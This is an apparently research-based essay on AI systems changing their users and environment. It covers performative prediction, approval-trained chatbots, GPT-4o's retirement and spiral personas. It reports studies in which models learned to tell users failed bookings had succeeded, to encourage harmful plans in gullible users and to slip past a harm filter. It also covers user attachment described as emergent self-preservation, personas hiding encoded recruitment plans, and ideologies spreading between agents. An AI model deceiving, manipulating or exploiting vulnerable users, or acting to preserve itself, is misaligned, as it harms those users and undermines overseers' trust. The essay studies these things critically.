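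The urn model does not compare allocations and keep the one that scores best, so the runaway feedback can occur without any incentive to produce it. The feedback entrenches a district's reputation for crime but makes the software no harder to replace. A rival product trained on the same records would inherit the same error.

### An incentive that ordinary training misses

Krueger and colleagues built two very small tasks in which a learner can do better by changing its future inputs. They called the tasks unit tests, after the short checks that programmers run on pieces of code. A learner passes if it ignores this opportunity.

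In the prediction test, the learner guesses two numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers vary randomly around zero, so the best guess for each is zero. However, if the guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and lowers the expected loss at the next step by the variance of the first number. If that variance is greater than 0.25, the bad guess lowers the total expected loss over the two steps.

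Ordinary training passes this test. Gradient descent changes each guess in whichever direction would lower the loss at the current step, and for the second number that direction is always towards zero. The first number's smaller spread lowers the loss only at the next step. The gradient at that step treats the spread as fixed, so it doesn't include the earlier guess's effect on it.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous action:

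| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns the learner 0.5 more now than cooperating, whatever it did last time. But cooperating adds 1 to the next reward, so a learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step and one that always defects averages −0.5. The training method counts only the current reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. Cooperating here means only that the learner accepts a loss now to improve its own later circumstances. A recommender would do the same if it showed an article that got few clicks today but made readers more predictable next week.

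With an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which makes actions more likely when they earn more reward, learners almost always defected.

### What happens when an outer loop copies the winners

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning systems. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the task. At regular intervals, an outer loop compares their latest scores, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and slightly varies settings such as how fast each one learns. The scoring rule stayed the same, but large populations often failed both tests, especially when copying was frequent.

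The outer loop fails where gradient descent passes because it copies whole learners without identifying which action caused a good score. A learner that guessed above 0.5 a moment ago has a low loss now, so the outer loop copies it along with its tendency to guess high. Large populations are more likely to contain such a learner, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it. This is selection acting on niche construction, since each learner's past actions have shaped its surroundings.

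More surprisingly, copying after every step can also preserve cooperation, because a learner gains from defecting only right after a cooperative step. Take five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. At the next step, the new copy earns 0.5 because the learner it replaced had cooperated, while the original defector earns −0.5. The outer loop then copies the new defector over the old one. From then on, both defectors follow earlier defections and earn −0.5, while the three cooperators earn 0, so the outer loop starts to replace the defectors.

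Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, sometimes failed without any outer loop. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the learner would defect. But a learner that mostly repeats its previous action mostly receives two of the payoffs in the table: −0.5 for defecting after defecting, and 0 for cooperating after cooperating. Its estimate for cooperating can then be as high as its estimate for defecting. In 3 of the first 5 runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

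The failure was less common than that suggests. It occurred in 10 of 30 runs, and only when the researchers gave the learner one artificial memory of defecting and set the previous action to "cooperate". Without this setup, Q-learning always learned to defect.

### Moving the learners around

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*. They run as many copies of the task as there are learners, and after each step every learner moves to a different copy. A learner that cooperates still gives up 0.5, but the benefit of 1 goes to whichever learner arrives next. Because the outer loop ranks learners against each other, cooperating helps a competitor. In the two-variant model earlier, A's resource stopped protecting A once B could use it equally well. Context swapping goes further, because the learner that creates the benefit moves away and a competitor receives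 it.

In both unit tests, swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training. But with ten learners and copying after every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also kept every Q-learning run from cooperating most of the time.

It did not work in a more complicated simulation of a news site, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the reader clicks on something. Readers change in two ways. They become more or less loyal to the site depending on how much the top article interests them, and they always grow more interested in the article's topic. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks.

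These rules guarantee that readers will change under any training method, so the experiment tested only whether an outer loop makes them change more. When the outer loop used 20 recommenders and copied between them every ten steps based on accuracy, predictions improved sooner. Readers' interests also moved faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of reader left.

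Some of the extra change might come from better predictions, so the researchers also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those with the outer loop caused more change than those without it, but below 60% they caused less. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the opportunity. If so, finding that a weak model doesn't change its users is poor evidence that a stronger one trained the same way won't.

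Context swapping did not clearly affect how much the readers changed when the outer loop was on, and it slowed learning when the outer loop was off. The researchers believe this is because the copies of the site drifted apart, so each recommender was repeatedly moved to readers who wanted different things. Real groups of users also differ, so this failure is more relevant to deployed products than context swapping's success in the unit tests.

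### Where repeated retraining settles

The same year, Perdomo and colleagues introduced *performative prediction*, a general theory of models that change what they predict. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an election forecast that changes turnout by drawing sympathy to the underdog.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once people have responded to that model. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss on a data point z. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if

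θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z is drawn from D(θ*)

In other words, θ* is the best model for the data that θ* itself produces, so retraining on that data changes nothing.

Suppose a chatbot gives replies of θ words, and users who get such replies come to prefer 60 + 0.5θ words on average. The developer starts at 100 words, measures a preference for 110, and retrains the chatbot to match. Users then prefer 115 words, and 117.5 after the next retraining. The process approaches 120 words, where the replies match the preference, although nobody chose that length. If each extra word raised users' preference by more than one word, retraining would never settle.

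A stable model need not be accurate about anything beyond its own data. In the policing example, sending every patrol to district B is stable, because all the new records then come from B, although nearly half of the crime is in A. Nor does a stable model necessarily have the lowest loss. A *performatively optimal* model minimises the loss while taking its own effect on the data into account:

θ_opt = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z is drawn from D(θ)

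The only difference is that the data now change with each θ considered. In Krueger's prediction test, the stable answer is to guess zero for both numbers. But if the first number's variance is above 0.25, guessing just over 0.5 for the second gives a lower long-run loss. Ordinary training moves learners towards the stable answer, while an outer loop can move them towards the lower loss. This lower loss, which would usually please a developer, comes from changing what the learner has to predict.

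Trivedi and colleagues argue that the harder a system exploits patterns in past data, the faster people, institutions and other algorithms adapt and make those patterns obsolete. That would erode the system's position. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes an opposite effect, *performative target shift*, in which an AI system may influence the preferences and values by which people later judge it, for example by gradually making them more willing to let AI systems act on their own. Neither paper tests its claim by experiment. If Großmann is right, a survey that finds users satisfied could partly reflect the system's effect on their standards.

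### Language models trained on approval

Krueger's learners were tiny, several with only a single adjustable number. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the same question in language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, and optimised it for the approval of simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as if users had given them a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on both.

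The experiments used four settings: therapy-like conversations, booking tickets, advice on risky choices, and political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the assistant's tool always returned an error. The assistant learned to tell users that their bookings had gone through, because users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool. The therapy chatbot learned to encourage drinking, gambling or theft in users who wanted someone to approve of it.

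Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users *gameable*, meaning a chatbot could win their approval by harmful means. The background notes described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans while responding appropriately to the rest.

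The chatbot could identify gameable users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In one version, the only difference was the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, and the chatbot learned to use this difference. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% with the others.

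The approval came within one or two turns, so ordinary training could connect it to the reply that prompted it without an outer loop, and the incentive was revealed from the start. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training became too unstable to produce much more harm than it had in the short conversations.

The obvious safeguards only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it judged harmful before training stopped the booking assistant from lying about bookings. But the assistant learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often detected no change in the harmful models, and they detected none when 2% of users were gameable.

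The experiment does not show that a system changed its users. Williams and colleagues distinguish *feedback gaming*, in which a system exploits the way people already give feedback, from *feedback tampering*, in which it alters people more deeply and lastingly, for instance by changing their values. They classify their own results as gaming. The gullible users were already gullible when the simulation began, and it had no way to make users more gullible over months. The chatbot's written reasoning sometimes showed a willingness to manipulate users, supposedly for their own good, but such text may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so it isn't enough to determine intent.

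### What later work has added

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users, and checked whether this gap grew with model size.

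In the therapy setting, larger models exploited gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. In the advice and political settings they exploited them more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. Models in the therapy setting were told that they were therapists and which users were vulnerable. In the advice setting, they had to infer vulnerability from how much a message seemed to ask for approval. When Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to resemble the therapy setting, the correlation moved towards the negative value found there. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but they are also better at noticing unstated weaknesses.

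Safety training, not size, provided the protection in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without that training exploited users about as much as the smallest chatbots. The training algorithm also matters. Williams and colleagues picked the best-rated replies from a large pool of conversations, so a rare harmful reply could enter the training data if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, which mostly reinforces what a model already tends to say. This difference resembles Krueger's finding that large populations are more likely to contain an outlier for the outer loop to copy.

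In the therapy and advice settings, replies that asked the user a question also tended to get more approval. A system can therefore learn a habit that prolongs conversations without doing anything a test for harm would flag. However, all of these users were simulated, and the largest model was far smaller than the leading chatbots of 2026.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, published by Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart reaction, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They trained new versions of the chatbot to score well on this prediction, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a randomised test with real users, a version with a small weight on hearts got 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and one with three times that weight got 28% more. Its tone also became more positive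 and bubbly. Giving hearts too much weight produced repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often used hearts to end a conversation warmly.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. Users whose share of heart reactions on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week. Training for hearts therefore indirectly trains for return visits, at least if the correlation survives the training. But the extra hearts don't show that anyone's tastes changed, since the same people may just have been reacting to warmer replies. Flattery can also backfire on a company. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered its users.

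The closest published case to Krueger's outer loop is also from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, the team collected conversations, had people rank alternative replies by how engaging they were, and trained the next model to produce the kind of reply that ranked well. The rankings supplied the main reward, and the team used predictions of whether a user would write back within ten minutes only to help choose training examples. After the public launch, they compared each new version with the current one in a seven-day randomised test. Seven of the eight deployed versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of how many people used the characters and 19.4% on a measure of how much those people used them.

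A week-long test gives a version much more time to change its users than a single reply does. If the change made them talk more, the test would count this in the version's favour, and the team would be more likely to build on it. The published results can't show whether users talked more for this reason or because the conversation was better. Nie and colleagues report one clear failure, in which version 12 learned to write replies that suited a model trained to predict users' preferences better than they suited the users. The model favoured version 12's replies 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, but engagement fell by 2.9% among the people who used the characters.

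Random assignment gives some of the protection of context swapping. It spreads the habits users formed before the test evenly across both groups, so a new version gets no credit for changes that an earlier one made. But people in both groups may have spent months with the current version. If they have grown used to its manner, a new version with a different manner starts at a disadvantage, even if people who had never used either would prefer it. The test would then favour versions that resemble the current one, much as the housing office's forms favoured its first chatbot, even though no version had learned to change its users.

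## How did users' attachment keep GPT-4o in service for six more months?

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, from May 2024 to August 2025. OpenAI then removed it, brought it back within days after users protested, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. GPT-4o thus stayed in service for six months after OpenAI first tried to replace it, which makes it a good case for studying whether a model's effects on its users can delay its removal.

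### From the flattering update to the retirement

OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had said that the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI's first explanation, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Williams and colleagues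 had produced much the same behaviour with simulated users a few months earlier.

That version lasted only a few days, so it can't explain most of the attachment to GPT-4o. OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in its first year, so people who say they miss GPT-4o may be thinking of different versions.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes some users who complained that their workflows had broken and others who felt they had lost a companion. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within three days of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring the model back. It returned for paying users only, and Altman said OpenAI would watch how many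 people used it before deciding how long to keep it.

In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement on 29 January, two weeks in advance. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that the protests had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep GPT-4o inside their custom chatbots until 3 April, OpenAI said.

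The 0.1% may still have been about 100,000 people, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which assumes 100 million daily users. Campaigners also objected to how OpenAI had calculated the figure. They pointed out in a petition, described in 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), that free users could not select GPT-4o and that ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5 unless they changed it back. This objection is fair, because if one user in twenty had a paid plan, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. Even so, 2% is a small share for a model that had been the default six months earlier.

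### What happened to API access

Reports differ on whether OpenAI also cut off GPT-4o in February 2026 for developers, who reach its models through an interface called the API. The confusion arises because the API offered several versions. One, called chatgpt-4o-latest, followed the version used in ChatGPT. The others were dated snapshots that stayed fixed. VentureBeat reported in November 2025 that chatgpt-4o-latest would end in February, but at first overstated what else this would affect, and later issued a correction. OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later edition of the OpenAI page give these dates:

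| Version in the API | Notice given | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
| Snapshot of 13 May 2024 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| Snapshots of 6 August and 20 November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |

As of early December 2026, developers can still use two versions of GPT-4o, but people who wanted the version they knew from ChatGPT lost access to it in February. OpenAI updated that version in March 2025 and never released a dated snapshot of it (Wu 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Users in the forum thread *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint* complained that the older snapshots behaved differently.

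### What users said they had lost

Three studies analysed what people posted about the removal. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and sorted them using ten categories. About 27% of the posts expressed relational attachment, for example by calling the model a friend, and about 13% expressed dependence on it for work. About a third expressed at least one of these, including 6.3% that expressed both.

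The users who depended on GPT-4o for work were in much the same position as the housing office. They had learned the model's quirks, worked out how to prompt it and built processes around its output. Some of that effort was wasted when the model changed.

The posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which had used a protest hashtag. The 27% is therefore a share of campaign posts and is weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general. Complaints about losing the choice of model also tended to appear alongside demands for rights. Lai concluded that this loss was a key catalyst of the protest, but the study's design can't establish cause.

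Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, used broader search terms to compare 74 Japanese and 76 English posts on X from 8 and 9 August. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to a more interdependent idea of the self in Japan but didn't measure this, and the kinds of people who use X may differ between the two languages. Naito also argues that attachment can lead companies to keep old models in service longer than is technically sensible, even when those models have known safety problems.

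Wu's study is much larger and covers the final retirement as well. It collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts by 6,270 authors in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them into categories that Wu had defined. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two categories:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
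|---|---|
| Trust and an ongoing relationship | 36.7% |
| The model's style and the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a shared history | 11.4% |

These percentages are provisional because Wu has so far checked the coding of reasons on only 200 posts, with one human coder. On most categories, the coder agreed moderately well with a panel of five language models.

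Many of these people could have valued GPT-4o without becoming dependent on it. The studies of dependence that this research cites mostly concern companion apps. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites a Harvard Business School study in which users of Replika, a companion chatbot, said they were more satisfied with that relationship than with any human ones except those with close family. About 37% called the chatbot a partner. Wu cites a study that followed 25 chatbot users for 12 weeks and found that their relationships with the chatbots generally formed gradually. Neither study can show that the chatbot caused the dependence, because lonelier people may be more likely to use one heavily. Keeman and Keeman also cite a clinical trial in which Woebot, a therapy chatbot, reduced symptoms of depression in young adults. That is better evidence that a chatbot can change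 its users, but the trial was designed to measure a benefit, and people can benefit from something without finding it hard to give up.

### Had the later models lost their empathy?

If GPT-4o was more empathetic than its successors, some users were simply defending a better product. To test whether it was more empathetic, Keeman and Keeman ran 14 scripted conversations five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. The topics included grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to the chatbot. An automated tool scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six measures.

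| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.115). GPT-4o was worse at recognising crises but better at avoiding unsafe advice. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who disclosed self-harm, its average crisis-recognition score fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

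The study doesn't settle whether users were wrong. It tested the models through the API with a short standard instruction, so it left out ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than GPT-5.2, which most paying users would have had instead. The first author's company makes the scoring tool, and nobody has yet validated its scores against those of human experts. A model can also score well on validating feelings but lack the humour or phrasing that someone had come to like.

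Keeman and Keeman suggest that people remembered GPT-4o's best moments because its replies varied more in quality than GPT-5-mini's. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it inspired no comparable campaign. Their explanation is that few people had ever talked to o4-mini at length. If so, exposure accounts for at least some of the attachment, as niche construction would predict.

### Applying the three criteria

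GPT-4o meets the first criterion, changing its environment, for at least some users. People had built habits, prompts and working methods around it, and some had come to rely on it for comfort. The number of such users is unknown because all the evidence comes from people who posted about it.

The evidence is weakest for the second criterion, which requires that the changes in users improved GPT-4o's chances against GPT-5, beyond any advantage its style gave it with people who had used neither model. Wu's categories show why this is hard to tell. A newcomer might like GPT-4o's style immediately, but only someone who had used it for a while could value a shared history with it. Trust could come from either the style or the history. A company could test this by randomly assigning new users to one of the two models for several months, then letting everyone choose between them without seeing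 the names. If those who started with GPT-4o chose it more often than those who started with GPT-5, using it had changed their preferences in its favour. None of the three studies of posts could make this comparison.

The evidence is unusually good for one part of the third criterion, a response caused by the change. OpenAI removed the model, users objected, and the company reversed its decision within days, citing their feedback. The users' reaction clearly caused the return, but it is less clear that GPT-4o's effects on them caused the reaction. OpenAI said it brought the model back because some users needed more time to move their work and some preferred its conversational style. The need for time to switch arose from using GPT-4o, but the preference for its style could just mean that those users found it a better model.

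Anger at OpenAI's handling of the change also played a part. In Wu's data, about a third of the posts that appealed to users' rights gave no other reason. People might have protested the same way over any tool a company took from them overnight.

GPT-4o's case is therefore probably one of niche construction and unplanned entrenchment, though nobody has shown how much of the delay these explain. VentureBeat reports that some researchers described the protests as a kind of emergent self-preservation. On their account, the model pleased people, who used it more and then campaigned to keep it, so GPT-4o appeared to defend itself through them. This could happen even if the model had no aims. The three studies analysed what users posted, not what GPT-4o had told them beforehand, so they can't show whether it ever encouraged anyone to campaign.

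### Does the retirement count against entrenchment?

Entrenchment only makes a system harder to replace, so GPT-4o's retirement doesn't refute it. But the retirement does show that the effect was weak once OpenAI had prepared for it. OpenAI did not reverse its decision, even though the main petition to keep GPT-4o had reached 23,930 signatures by October and Wu found that daily #keep4o posts peaked around the retirement in February 2026, higher than in August 2025.

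Since August, free users had lost the option to select GPT-4o, so few new people could grow used to it. From September, ChatGPT switched models partway through some emotional conversations, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI had also made its newer models warmer, which gave them some of GPT-4o's advantage, as happens with B in the two-variant model.

Keeping GPT-4o had also become riskier for OpenAI. Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 alleged that the model manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits when it announced GPT-4o's retirement, and gave only low usage and better successors as its reasons. But if the lawsuits influenced the decision, the traits that won GPT-4o its supporters also helped end its service, which would be a case of negative niche construction.

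OpenAI retired the weights behind ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o, but a demand for warmth that GPT-4o had helped to create influenced the company's next models. Users' old conversations stayed in ChatGPT and continued with newer models, which made it easier to switch to another OpenAI model but not to a competitor's. Users' attachment to a model could therefore help its developer keep customers even if it didn't keep the model in service.

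Campaigners asked for less over time. By July 2026, one coalition wanted OpenAI to publish the weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. Anthropic had already promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. Such a promise could give attached users some reassurance without delaying a replacement, because it doesn't require keeping the old model in service.

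### When the users come with the business

Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters, shows what can happen to users' attachments when a company fails. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the brand, apps and AI models, with an offer of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The service will keep running and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million and the number of user accounts included at 21 million. A court still has to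 approve the sale.

The buyer seems to have valued the chats. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reported that an earlier version of its offer depended on a court order that would transfer them without asking users again. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reported that the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia have questioned whether the company should be able to sell the chats and models at all.

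This is close to an ecological inheritance, since a new owner would take over an environment that Character.AI and its users built together. The sale price doesn't show what that inheritance is worth, because it also covers the brand, apps and models. Users' attachment didn't keep the company solvent, but it may help the new owner keep those users, because anyone who leaves will have to rebuild their characters elsewhere. When Soulmate, another companion app, shut down, some users tried to rebuild theirs elsewhere and others grieved as though someone had died, according to research that Lai cites.

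## Can a chatbot persona spread between people and models without a plan?

Some users were attached to one persona that had appeared in their conversations with GPT-4o, more than to the model in general. From April 2025, many of these users said their chatbot had "awakened", and their personas were very similar. The personas had names, called themselves conscious and repeatedly used the spiral as a symbol of self-awareness and unity among AIs, so the researcher Adele Lopez named them *spiral personas*.

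*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes how a typical case developed. The user reported an awakening, sometimes after trying a "seed", a short prompt written to bring out such a persona. The user then posted on the persona's behalf, mostly in the chatbot's words, and posted less and less about their earlier interests. Some users made "spores", files that describe one persona so that it can be revived in a new conversation or in another company's model. Others founded forums, campaigned for AI systems' rights to memory and continued existence, or wrote manifestos that they hoped would enter the training data of later models. About 30% of cases led to a project of this kind, according to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a follow-up that Lopez wrote in March 2026.

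Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, although GPT-4o had been available since May 2024, and a sudden rise at the start of April 2025. That was several weeks before OpenAI released the flattering version it had to withdraw, so Lopez suspects an earlier update, on 27 March. The vast majority of cases began with GPT-4o, but by Lopez's figures the model was also answering about 65% of ChatGPT queries, so its share of cases is less telling than it sounds. Lopez's finding that hardly anyone's persona had first appeared in another company's model is more telling.

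### A sample of people who posted

Lopez collected the cases by reading hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, without using AI to search or sort them. This was enough to establish that the pattern existed, but not how common it was, because people who kept their personas private left nothing to find. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) gives Lopez's estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, across five platforms. That would be one case for every 19,000 daily ChatGPT users, based on Lopez's assumed total of 190 million.

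The sample is also weak evidence about causes. Lopez lists heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but had no comparison group of similar people whose chatbots never "awakened". Full transcripts were rare, so it is usually impossible to tell whether the user or the chatbot first suggested posting anything.

Public posts also can't establish how much harm was done. Lopez calls a persona parasitic only if it harms its user, and thinks most of these personas do, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. In *Spiralware*, Tom Pollak, who studies AI-associated delusions, is more inclined to think that many experiences with them are benign or even valuable.

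### What is it that spreads?

Lopez treats the persona as the agent in these cases and the model as little more than the material it runs on. Nyx (2026) argues in *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* that this understates the model's role. If GPT-4o produced spiral personas spontaneously and other models mostly kept them going, something about GPT-4o made those personas likely.

Raymond Douglas argues instead, in *Persona Parasitology* (2026), that what gets copied is a pattern of information that can live in both models and people. On this view, the persona is a symptom of the pattern, as a cough is a symptom of a virus. Such patterns meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection fairly well.

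We can therefore infer little from a persona's intentions about what the pattern is selected for. Suppose two personas are equally fond of their users and equally honest. One asks for nothing, while the other often expresses distress at being forgotten, so its user saves a description of it and shares the file. After a year there will probably be more copies of the second, although neither persona deceived anyone or tried to spread. Douglas points out that selection could favour personas that appear to suffer, or that really do. We can't conclude from a persona's good intentions that the pattern is harmless, but we also can't dismiss its reports of distress merely because they help the pattern spread.

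Some of the texts contain plans. Lopez decoded a conversation that two users' chatbots held in a simple computer encoding, probably without either user understanding it. It included a commitment to non-violence, but also a posting schedule and a scheme for recruiting people. This is the best evidence for a deliberate campaign, but it is weak, because Lopez describes most of the personas' takeover plans as silly and unrealistic, and a model imitating science fiction would write plans too. To show that planning caused the spread, someone would have to find that patterns containing plans spread further than those without them.

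A spore also makes a persona harder to get rid of but the model underneath it easier to replace. It helps a user move the persona from GPT-4o to a rival, so someone who cares mostly about the persona can switch models more easily.

### How much copying would it take?

In epidemiology, R is the average number of new cases that each case causes. If R is above 1, an outbreak sustains itself, and if R is below 1, the outbreak fades unless new cases keep arriving from elsewhere.

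Nobody has measured R for spiral personas, but Lopez's figures allow a rough calculation for seeds. Suppose that 30% of users with a persona post a seed, which is generous because the 30% covers projects of every kind. Suppose also that a seed works half the time, as the few that Lopez tried on GPT-5 did. If n newcomers try each of these users' seeds, then

R = 0.3 × 0.5 × n = 0.15n

and R reaches 1 only when n is about 7. With fewer newcomers, copying adds to the cases that arise spontaneously but can't replace them. Each spontaneous case leads to 1/(1 − R) cases in total, counting itself, so an R of 0.5 would double the number. A seed that works once may also not lead to a lasting attachment, which would push the required n higher still.

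### Why the route should affect the harm

A parasite that takes more from its host may reproduce faster, but it gains nothing if the host dies before passing it on. Parasitologists therefore expect the amount of harm to depend on how a parasite travels. Douglas applies this to four routes:

| Route | What the pattern needs from the user | Harm the route allows |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | Coming back for weeks or months | Low |
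| Public posting | Staying well enough to post and persuade | Higher |
| Training data | Uploading some text once | Highest |
| Contact between AIs | Nothing, if no person relays the messages | No limit set by the user's health |

Personas that get people to post a lot should end up more harmful than those that people talk to in private. Private use isn't safe either, because it could favour personas that capture as much of a user's devotion as possible while leaving them just able to function. When users post publicly, a breakdown may make them less persuasive but attract more attention. Harming users doesn't stop a persona from spreading through training data, but it may not help it spread either.

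Sydney, an erratic character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, shows that a persona can spread to later models through training data. Microsoft removed it within weeks, but its conversations were already all over blogs, newspapers and social networks, and they ended up in later models' training data. In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) had 12 models write fables under three kinds of instruction, one of which gave the model only Sydney's name. Under that instruction, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote in strings of near-identical phrases, a habit of the original Sydney that probably came from a technical fault in how Bing generated text. Because Claude was given Sydney's name, this result shows that a later model can play the persona when asked, but not that the persona returns unprompted.

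*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested in a laboratory setting whether an ideology can spread between AIs. The researchers set up teams of six AI agents on a shared coding project and instructed one agent to hold an ideology and spread it by private message. They had found effective instructions through an evolutionary search, in which another model repeatedly rewrote the candidates and the researchers scored them by how well they spread. They counted an agent as infected if its own memory file clearly advocated the ideology at the end.

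Harmless ideologies, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread better than harmful ones. Belief in AI supremacy took hold among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ideologies spread much less when the infected agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to pass the idea on. A brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped almost all of the spread.

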